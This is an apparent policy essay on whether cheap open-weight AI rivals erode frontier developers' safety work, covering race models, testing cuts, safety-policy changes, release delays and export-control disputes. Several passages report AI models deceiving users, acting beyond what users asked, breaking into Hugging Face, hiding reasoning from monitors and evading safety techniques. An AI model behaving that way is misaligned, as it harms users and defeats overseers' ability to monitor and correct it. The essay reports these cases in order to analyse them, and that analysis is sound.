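|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 75 | 60% |
| 4 | 40 | 30 | 38% |
| 5 | 40 | 32 | 50% |
| 5 | 80 | 64 | 65% |

A cheap rival that cuts the prize by 60% makes the race safer, even if the rival joins the race. If it cuts the prize by 20% and joins, the companies spend less in total, but the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 65%.

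Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster usually becomes more likely when teams know one another's skill. For the teams in the first row, the chance would rise from 60% to 68%, because the leader would cut safety whenever the runner-up was close. AI developers can see their rivals' benchmark scores, and anyone can test an open-weight model in detail.

The race model probably overstates how careful AI companies are. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that every team in the model gets nothing after a disaster, so the model assumes that the disaster hits all of them equally. A company that expected to survive while outsiders suffered would cut safety further than the model predicts.

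It also matters whether a cheap rival is racing. Nvidia and Amazon publish models partly to sell chips and cloud computing, so they can reduce the profits from winning without trying to win. Moonshot and Zhipu look more like extra competitors. They are also behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead. A laboratory game is weak evidence of how a company with lawyers and shareholders would behave, but the result fits the worry that laggards take the most risks.

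Rivals might instead agree not to race. Stafford and Trager (2022) model a bargain in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of leading are high, the bargain works only if the gap between leader and laggard is neither too large nor too small. Open-weight models could undermine such a bargain, because the laggard can download some of what the leader would have offered.

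### How quickly do cheap rivals catch up?

All these models treat the prize as a single sum, but a developer earns money at every stage and repeatedly decides whether to go further. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies making that decision. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Every advance of the frontier adds a risk of disaster that would end both companies' profits for good. A company has reason to continue as long as progress raises its profits by a larger percentage than the added chance of disaster.

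Only the percentage matters, so a price war that cut profits from every present and future model by 60% would not change the decision or slow the race.

Cheap rivals could even speed up development. Suppose a developer earns 100 a year from its current model and would earn 110 from a better one. If building the better model carries a 15% chance of disaster, its expected earnings are 85% of 110, or 93.5, so the developer should keep the current model. If an open-weight model then becomes available that does much of what the current model does, the developer can charge only for what its own model does better. Its earnings from either model fall by 60, to 40 for the current model and 50 for the better one. The better model's expected earnings are now 85% of 50, or 42.5, which is more than 40, so the developer should build it.

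Anthropic is already in a similar position, because most of its revenue comes from recent models.

The result changes if the rival catches up quickly. If the open-weight developer matched the better model after four months, the extra 10 a year would last only a third of a year and total about 3.3, far too little to justify a 15% chance of losing 40 a year for good. With a two-year lag the company would collect about 20, and going on could still be a bad bet unless it expected another improvement to follow. Developers usually do expect one, because each model helps them build the next. A company that stops therefore falls behind on later models as well as losing the income from this one.

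## Have developers cut safety work under competitive pressure?

Since early 2025, developers have shortened safety tests, published safety reports late and weakened their promises. When they gave a reason, they usually cited their rivals' conduct or their own efficiency, and none mentioned falling prices. During the price cuts of June to November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic added to their safety work.

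If low prices were causing developers to cut safety work, the cuts should come soon after prices fall and be deeper at companies that lose money than at those with ample profits. They should also start with the most expensive items, such as long testing before release, computing for safety research, and enforcement that drives away paying customers. Dropping outside evaluators and written reports would save a company very little.

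Price competition is also different from the race to release better models sooner. A company that skips two weeks of testing to launch first might do the same if every developer charged twice as much.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3. One person who tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into the tests. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

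Neither account mentions price. OpenAI launched o3 that month at a blended price 18 times that of DeepSeek's R1, so it was almost certainly not trying to match the cheapest seller. It did not cut o3's price until June.

Shorter testing would not have saved much money either. OpenAI's revenue averaged about $250 million a week in 2025. If o3 raised revenue by 10%, four more weeks of testing would have cost about $100 million in sales, equal to 0.5% of the company's operating loss for the year. OpenAI had also announced a funding round of up to $40 billion less than two weeks before the report.

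When DeepSeek released R1 in January, it came close to OpenAI's best reasoning model, which showed that OpenAI's lead was only a few months. That may also have put pressure on OpenAI, and it would have been just as good a reason to hurry if DeepSeek had charged OpenAI's prices.

### Late and missing safety reports

Developers usually publish a report on a model's safety tests, called a system card or model card, when they release the model. In 2025 several developers released models before publishing these reports.

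| Model | Released in 2025 | Safety report | Developer's finances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | February | About three weeks later | Large losses |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | March | About three weeks later | Large profits |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | April | None | Large losses |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | May | Same day | Large losses |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July | About six weeks later | Large losses |

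Google described its release as experimental. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so did not need a report.

Google published its report late, though it could most easily have afforded to publish on time, while Anthropic published on the day of release despite making a large loss that year. A report costs very little once the tests are finished, so a company trying to save money would cut other things first. If a report was late because the tests weren't finished, the developer was probably in a hurry.

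### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous abilities. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

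This clause does not depend on price. A competitor could trigger it by releasing an expensive model with no safeguards, but not by selling a well-protected model for a tenth of OpenAI's price.

Anthropic has changed its promises more. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models become too dangerous for its safeguards. It also let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay from June 2026, traces how the policy then loosened. Version 2.0 replaced some numerical thresholds with qualitative ones in October 2024, and version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause on February 24, 2026. Anthropic replaced that commitment with safety goals that it calls nonbinding and a promise to report regularly on risk, with outside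 review in some cases.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that a company that pauses alone leaves the frontier to developers with weaker protections. TIME reported that Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. That promise may therefore stop applying if a rival catches up, regardless of the rival's prices. The version of the policy in force since July (2026) has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors".

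GovAI, an AI policy research institute, accepted much of Anthropic's reasoning, according to the essay. It noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections, and it considered an honest policy better than a promise the company would not keep. But it warned that the many developers who had modelled their policies on Anthropic's might now weaken theirs too.

The timing partly fits the argument about cheap models. Anthropic cut the price of its best model three months before version 3.0, and it was losing money when it dropped the pledge. But it also raised $30 billion that month and its revenue was growing fast, so it could have afforded a pause.

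Anthropic loosened the policy as its valuation rose. Investors valued it at about $4 billion when it wrote the first version and at $380 billion when it removed the pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that the growth investors expected made a pause harder to contemplate, since PitchBook estimated that the later valuation required $345 billion to $450 billion of revenue in 2030. On this account, large expected profits led Anthropic to weaken its promise, and cheap rivals would have eased the pressure by shrinking those profits. The essay can't establish this, because Anthropic's rivals were also getting faster as its valuation rose.

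Investors showed little interest in the policy itself. SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 after version 2.0 of the policy and to 1.7 a year later, but Anthropic's valuation kept rising. By contrast, in a highly visible dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, lost a $200 million contract and told a court that billions of dollars of revenue were at risk. The essay concludes that customers and investors can reward a public refusal but not a cautious decision about training, because they never see such decisions.

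### What changed during the price war

*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development and gave outside evaluators lasting access. The company had cut the price of Fable's cached input 11 days earlier.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) said two things had changed his mind. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because models were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face, and thought that a more capable group of AI agents with similar faults could cause catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He said commercial incentives worsened the risks in general, but he didn't mention prices or margins.

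Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's, so they can examine how it trains its models as well as the finished product. Anthropic announced in October that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had this access. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The four organisations that OpenAI embedded in November also publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

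This is weak evidence against the argument about cheap models, because evaluators cost so little. The company risks more from what they might publish.

Amodei would see OpenAI's decision as an example of his "race to the top", in which a company's good practices put pressure on its rivals to copy them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

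But OpenAI had its own reasons, since one of its models had broken into Hugging Face. The White House had also published an accord that advocated similar steps across the industry. *Two Anthropics* (Dubach, 2026) raises the same doubt about the safety policies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted after Anthropic's. Companies facing the same regulatory pressure may arrive at similar policies without copying each other.

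Delays are a better test because they cost much more. OpenAI was still making large losses in November when it said that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases. On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. He said the company would use the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects from the teams that make its models more capable. If Anthropic had about 500 safety staff, as the estimate of its safety budget assumed, the move would increase their number by about a fifth.

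Amodei said he would extend the six-week delay for Anthropic's latest frontier model if he was not satisfied with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic is continuing its smaller research projects and has separately postponed the general release of some advanced models (Prokerala, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*).

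The six weeks could cost about $660 million, again assuming that a new model would raise revenue by 10% and that the training delays the release by its full length. That is slightly more than the $600 million in revenue that Anthropic lost to lower prices and discounts in the third quarter. The cost would be smaller if the company made up some of the time later.

Anthropic listed its shares on November 19 after raising $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It announced the training delay 11 days later. The new money may not explain the delay, because Anthropic already had a large cash reserve and had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, before the shares began trading.

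Competition still affected Anthropic's plans during these months. A week after Amodei's first essay, The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) reported that the company was weighing a new release to counter OpenAI's momentum from GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 three days later. There is no sign that it skipped any tests to do so, and OpenAI sold its best model at the same price as Fable 5.1.

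The State of AI reports that Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation and later resigned, called the company's safety work sincere but hard to protect while competitors are moving. He too was describing the pace of competition.

### What Anthropic told investors

Companies selling shares to the public must disclose what could hurt their business and can be liable for misleading statements. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that safety measures may slow its capability gains relative to competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). It also warns that its directors' duties to the public may conflict with its financial performance. Anthropic is warning that safety could reduce revenue, whereas the argument about cheap models is that lower revenue reduces safety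 work.

The prospectus also describes safety problems that more money might not solve. Anthropic warns that its models are getting better at evading some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also warns that Claude increasingly carries out the company's research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Rijo reports that in an amendment a week later, Anthropic said it might "imminently meet" its policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

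Commentators have mostly taken the filing as a sign that Anthropic would not sacrifice much for safety on its own. Mowshowitz concluded in October that embedded evaluators were the only part of Amodei's plan the company would carry out alone. Amodei's first essay supports that reading. He wrote that common limits on the pace of development would need coordination among companies, and that some forms of it would need government support for legal reasons.

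Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* criticises this kind of condition. It argues that a developer will never have to keep a promise to slow down only if every other frontier developer verifiably does the same, because at least one of them will refuse. The author admits that this doesn't prove Anthropic intends to avoid the promise.

The November delay counts against the strongest version of both criticisms, since Anthropic slowed one training run without waiting for anyone. It also suggests that the old pledge was a poor guide to the company's behaviour. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that a prediction market put the chance of Anthropic ever pausing at about a third when the first policy was new and at about 2% by June 2026. Five months later the company delayed the start of a major training run, though that might not count as a pause under the market's rules.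 The delay was voluntary, so Anthropic could choose not to delay another run, and six weeks is much less than the industry-wide slowdown Amodei has called for.

Public shareholders are a new source of pressure. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* predicted that analysts might call Anthropic slow and "too safe" if OpenAI released a stronger model. So far investors have not reacted badly to its caution. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, EconoTimes reports, after Anthropic had disclosed the month-long training delay and its possible effect on growth. But that is only one day's trading, and buyers may have cared far more about the company's growth than about the delay.

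### How much can shrinking profits explain?

Shrinking profits probably explain very little of the weakening of safety work so far. The shorter tests and most of the late reports came before the price cuts of 2026, and Anthropic removed its pause pledge while it was taking in large amounts of money. Managers' decisions about how to use money also seem to matter more than the amount available. Safety work might have gained $36 million from the revenue lost to lower prices, while the November delay may have cost Anthropic 18 times that amount.

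The missing references to price are weaker evidence than the timing. A company that cut testing because of thin margins would have good reason to blame reckless competitors instead, since admitting it was short of money would alarm investors and customers. Anthropic and OpenAI could also have reduced safety's share of computing over the summer without outsiders noticing, because neither regularly publishes that figure.

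Low prices could contribute indirectly by making rivals more threatening. An open-weight model that is both cheap and nearly as good takes customers from the leader and shortens its head start, and a manager who rushes the next release in response may not know which of the two worried them more. In 2025 and 2026, though, Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be responding most often to each other.

It is also not yet known whether frontier developers would cut safety work if they were running out of money, because investors have kept funding them. Zhipu has been much closer to running out. Its gross margin on selling access to its models nearly vanished during the Chinese price war of 2024, but it has not published enough about its testing to show whether it cut safety work that year.

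## Does a cheap rival make it pointless to hold back a risky model?

A fast, cheap rival weakens the case for holding back a risky model, but in 2026 rivals were too slow to make holding back pointless. Developers kept their best models from ordinary customers for a few weeks or a couple of months, while open-weight models took about four months to match the frontier in general ability and six or seven months to match it in hacking.

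A developer can charge high prices for a model only until rivals match it, so delaying the release uses up some of the months in which the developer can recover the model's cost. The delay protects people only while nobody else offers the same dangerous ability. A rival that catches up quickly shortens both periods. If the rival also publishes its model's weights, anyone can run that model without safeguards, and nobody can recall it.

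### What a three-month delay costs

Suppose a frontier model cost $1 billion to train. It earns $500 million a month after serving costs until an open-weight rival matches it, and nothing after that. The developer holds the model back for three months, and the rival arrives on the same date whatever the developer does.

| | Unmatched for 12 months | Unmatched for 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings if released at once | $6.0 billion | $2.0 billion |
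| Earnings after a three-month delay | $4.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Earnings lost | $1.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Share of earnings lost | 25% | 75% |
| Profit after training cost and delay | $3.5 billion | −$0.5 billion |

The delay costs $1.5 billion in both cases, but with the faster rival that is three quarters of what the model could have earned, enough to turn a profit into a loss. A company with large reserves could afford that once, but not a company that needs each model to pay for the next.

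Scrapping the model altogether would cost $6 billion in the first case and $2 billion in the second. A fast rival therefore makes it cheaper to abandon a model that turns out to be dangerous, because the model would soon have stopped making money anyway.

A rival that depends on distillation can't start copying a model until it can send the model requests. If the four months begin only at release, the developer still earns its $2 billion, three months later than planned. A delay then costs much less, unless another frontier developer takes the customers in the meantime.

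### What the delay buys

Hacking is the clearest case for holding back a model, because defenders can use the delay to repair software. Suppose a model can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used programs, and defenders with early access can fix 1,500 a month. They will have fixed 6,000 if an open-weight model with the same ability appears after four months, and all of them if it takes seven. If the developer had released the model to everyone on the first day, attackers could have started exploiting the flaws before any were fixed.

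Holding back a risky model is pointless only if a comparable open model arrives within weeks or defenders don't use the delay. Once the open model is out, the closed model's safeguards also protect less, because a determined attacker can switch to the open one.

Some dangers come from a model's own behaviour, such as deceiving its users or doing things they didn't ask for. A rival's equally capable model may not have the same fault, so holding back the faulty one can prevent harm even if the rival's model is already on sale.

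### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

Developers chose some of the restrictions of 2026, and the US government imposed or requested others.

| Date | Model | What happened | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic gave access only to selected partners | Anthropic |
| June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic withdrew both for a time | US government |
| June | GPT-5.6 | OpenAI released it in stages | US government, by request |
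| August 7 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI slowed the release for more testing | OpenAI |
| September 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI cancelled the release | OpenAI |
| October 24 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot reduced its hacking ability before publishing the weights | Moonshot |

Anthropic refused to release Mythos Preview publicly until it had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The model could find software flaws and write programs that exploit them to break in, with little human help. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, as Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic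 Unveils Claude Mythos Preview With Partner-Only Access Under Project Glasswing*.

Anthropic meant its partner programme, Project Glasswing, to give defenders a head start. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon's cloud business, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The programme started with nearly 50 partners, and Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic also offered up to $100 million in free usage and $4 million for groups that secure open-source software, Particle.news reports.

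Finding flaws was faster than fixing them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes checking, disclosing and patching flaws as the new bottleneck. Many partners were using Mythos to write patches and to check new software before release. A patch protects only the machines whose owners install it, so some systems will still be vulnerable when an open-weight model as capable as Mythos arrives.

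At first Anthropic announced no plans to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that the company had never before published a model card without putting the model on sale. Within two months, on June 2, Anthropic promised models of the same class to all customers within weeks, a day after announcing plans to list its shares, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic expands Glasswing as it promises public Claude Mythos-class model releases* (2026). Fable 5 went on sale that month, while Mythos 5 remained available only to vetted partners.

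Anthropic kept this arrangement for later versions. Sacra reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but that Mythos has different safeguards and is available only through trusted programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences. The company can therefore sell a safeguarded version widely and still withhold the riskiest abilities.

Anthropic hasn't published what the two-month wait cost. Fable 5 later made up 11.4% of what businesses on Ramp's platform spent on Anthropic's models. At the same share of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter, the wait would have cost about $440 million a month, close to the figure in the invented example, or nearly $900 million in total. That estimate is probably too high, because many of Fable's customers would otherwise have bought Opus. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter.

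Restricted access also brought in some money. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Claude Fast's *Claude Mythos Preview*, two and a half times the later price of Fable 5. But 200 partners would each have to spend $2.5 million a month to bring in $500 million a month. Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers spent an average of about $2.2 million each in a year, by Sacra's figures. Selling to partners can pay for part of a delay, but it is unlikely to replace the revenue from a general release unless a few of them buy enormous amounts.

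### Why did OpenAI cancel GPT-6.1 Astra?

OpenAI had already slowed the release of the first Astra model in August to test its hacking abilities further, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 3 it released the model to a limited set of organisations, with other paying customers to follow within days. It reserved the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

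Astra's price premium lasted about as long as the extra testing had taken, because OpenAI soon undercut it with GPT-6.1 Sol. A cheap rival from another company was at most an indirect cause.

On September 28, in the middle of these price cuts, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking with them. The model's persistence also made it better at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the unauthorised behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Researchers had expected the model to be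 much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

A cheap rival gave OpenAI no reason to release this model. An agent that deceives its users is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. Businesses that had trusted it with their files would have been among the first to suffer, so cancelling it protected OpenAI's sales to some extent.

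Cancelling the model also cost OpenAI fairly little. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned. If the cancelled model would have raised revenue by 10%, OpenAI lost roughly $190 million to $520 million, which is small compared with its operating losses. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra at its full price, and GPT-6.1 Sol went on sale the day after the cancellation.

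A shortage of computing power further reduced the cost of delay. Earlier in September, heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). A company whose machines are already fully used loses less by delaying a model, because those machines keep earning money from the models it already sells.

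OpenAI may also have benefited from the announcement. Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, while the industry was under pressure over the misuse of its models.

Anthropic seemed less cautious than OpenAI during these weeks. In mid-August it insisted that its safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In early September it said that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes this as striking a commercially friendly note. More accurate filters could produce these reductions without letting through more dangerous requests, so the figures don't show that Anthropic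 lowered its standards to win customers.

### How soon did open-weight models offer the same abilities?

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 100 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. K3 came close to the best closed models at ordinary coding, but not at hacking. A week after its release, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment. One of the tests gives a model a known flaw and measures whether it can build a complete, working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

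Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos in April still mattered in July. Anyone could download a model that did much of Claude's everyday work, but not one that matched Mythos at breaking into computers. A score of 32% is hardly reassuring, though, because an attacker needs only one working exploit and can train a downloaded model further.

If open models catch up in general ability after four months and in hacking after six or seven, a frontier developer loses most of its ability to charge high prices before dangerous hacking ability becomes widely available. Holding a model back for six months would then cost the developer at most four months of high earnings and would still delay the danger by six months.

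The next Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, suggests that a cheap rival can hold back risky abilities too. When Moonshot introduced it on October 24, the company said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking ability because of fears about AI-powered attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot sold the model at a fifth of Fable 5.1's list price, so low prices didn't stop it from taking this precaution. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Maier points out that Moonshot had promised the weights by November 4, and that until then nobody outside the company could check its figures.

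Weakening a model's skill should protect the public better than training the model to refuse, because an attacker has to teach it the skill again. But the original K3 is still available, and other open-weight developers may not follow Moonshot. A single equally capable model with its hacking skills intact is enough to end the benefit of other developers' restraint.

### When the government decides

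Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because it had to comply with US export controls, so the withdrawal doesn't show whether the company is willing to give up revenue. Anthropic apologised to customers for the disruption in the announcements collected on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. It later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with government approval.

OpenAI had a little more choice over GPT-5.6. *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, by Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, reports that the administration made the request because of security concerns. It also describes growing confusion in the industry about the government's wish to review models before release. A company can't easily refuse such a request, so its compliance is weak evidence of voluntary restraint.

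A sudden withdrawal, unlike a planned delay, gives existing customers a reason to switch to open-weight models. Moonshot published K3 only weeks after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

### Should the strongest models stay inside the company?

A developer may still benefit from a model it doesn't sell. In August Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better than its other models at many internal tasks. Its staff used Model 2 and Mythos 5 heavily for coding, agent work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic described Model 2 as exploratory and said it had never intended to release it, so keeping it internal isn't an example of giving up sales for safety.

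A developer can offset part of what it loses by delaying a model's release if it uses the model internally. If a new model made researchers 20% more productive, Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would speed up by about 11%. Over a three-month delay, the developer would gain roughly ten extra days of progress.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who said that, by November, many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Researchers said these models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false account of it for human monitors. The companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new ones at all. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training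 to stop. Some employees feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

Cheap rivals could give a developer a commercial reason to keep a model for internal use. If a released model's price would fall within months and competitors could train on its answers, the company may gain more by using it privately to build the next one. The public would have no access to the model, but the company would still be running it and might be advancing faster.

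Keeping a model internal doesn't remove the danger. An unreleased OpenAI model carried out the Hugging Face break-in. An Anthropic spokesperson made the same objection to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson said Anthropic might slow down or hold back even when that cost it money.

Price competition matters much more if a company keeps its new models internal permanently than if it only delays their release. Anthropic depends on recent models for most of its revenue, so if it stopped releasing new ones, it would soon lose most of its price premium while still owing tens of billions of dollars for computing. Mills describes a possible compromise in which companies keep their strongest models to themselves and sell products built with them for business, science and mathematics. That could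 earn money while giving outsiders less opportunity to misuse or copy the models, but it would not reduce the risk of accidents inside the company.

OpenAI has proposed common limits as another answer. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each new level of capability before going further, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. A common rule could remove that disadvantage between OpenAI and Anthropic, but an open-weight developer that stayed outside the agreement could still catch up with the models the two companies were already selling.

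## Should cheap open-weight models be restricted to protect safety?

Banning cheap open-weight models would be a poor way to pay for safety work. If Anthropic's estimated budget is a guide, about 3.5 cents of each extra dollar customers paid would go to safety. Attackers could still download the same models. Safety rules for all developers, or funding that doesn't depend on anyone's profit, would achieve more for each dollar, although neither would remove models that people have already copied.

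### The dispute of July 2026

The US government considered restrictions long before Moonshot released Kimi K3. In 2025 the Commerce Department thought about adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, which stops American companies from supplying a listed company without a licence. The White House considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that officials who feared stifling innovation stopped these plans. At least one of those officials had left by July 2026, when K3's near-frontier performance revived the idea of restrictions.

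On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. The same day, nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump not to block Chinese models, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*. One founder, Suhail Doshi, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die" if Trump blocked them.

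Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM and 21 others published an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed, Constantin (2026) noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI signed within a day and Google the day after, 心怡 reports. By August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories, including Amazon and SpaceX but not Anthropic, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

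Amodei replied on July 27 in a statement on Anthropic's website, writing that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months, leading developers "or their allies" had brought the administration an idea for banning open-source models. Both accounts could be true if the ideas came from people outside Anthropic. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signalled that he opposed a ban, though Fortune (2026) noted that he did not say so directly.

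The companies that warned about open models may therefore never have asked for a ban. A White House official called reports of a ban "baseless speculation".

### Arguments and interests

The strongest argument for restriction is that nobody can recall published weights. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated Chinese models with the House's China committee, adds that anyone can remove the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Its report doesn't name the developer, which may compete with Zhipu, but the US standards agency, NIST, also rated the model the most capable open-weight model yet at hacking. The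 five-month gap is slightly shorter than the six- or seven-month lag that Epoch AI estimated for cybersecurity.

The committee also describes break-ins at several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

The letter's signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They add that closed models can also fail or be misused, in ways outsiders cannot detect. Researchers with the weights can record a model's internal activity, retrain it, or remove its safeguards to see how they break. Through an API, they see mostly text, and the developer can end their access at any time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing the Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

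This is a good argument that open models help people learn about safety, but a weaker one that the models themselves are safe, because a researcher who finds a fault cannot fix the copies already in use.

Amodei accepts that open models widen access and strengthen competition, but he doubts that wide access always favours defenders. He fears that in biology, capable models could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences take years to deploy. The signatories' argument applies better to hacking, since defenders can use a model to find and patch flaws.

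Each side would gain financially from its own proposals. Open models could help the signatories that rent out computers or, as Shepard (2026) points out, sell chips, and could keep costs down for the start-ups. Amodei concedes that a ban "would protect US AI companies from competition". He supports tighter limits on chip sales to China and action against distillation, and both would also slow Anthropic's cheapest rivals. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed developers of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

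### Would protecting profits protect safety?

Amodei's best argument against banning American businesses from using Chinese models is that criminals and hostile states are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban would do nothing to stop misuse. If he is right, a ban could improve safety mainly by raising frontier developers' profits, and the developers would have to spend some of the extra money on safety for that to work.

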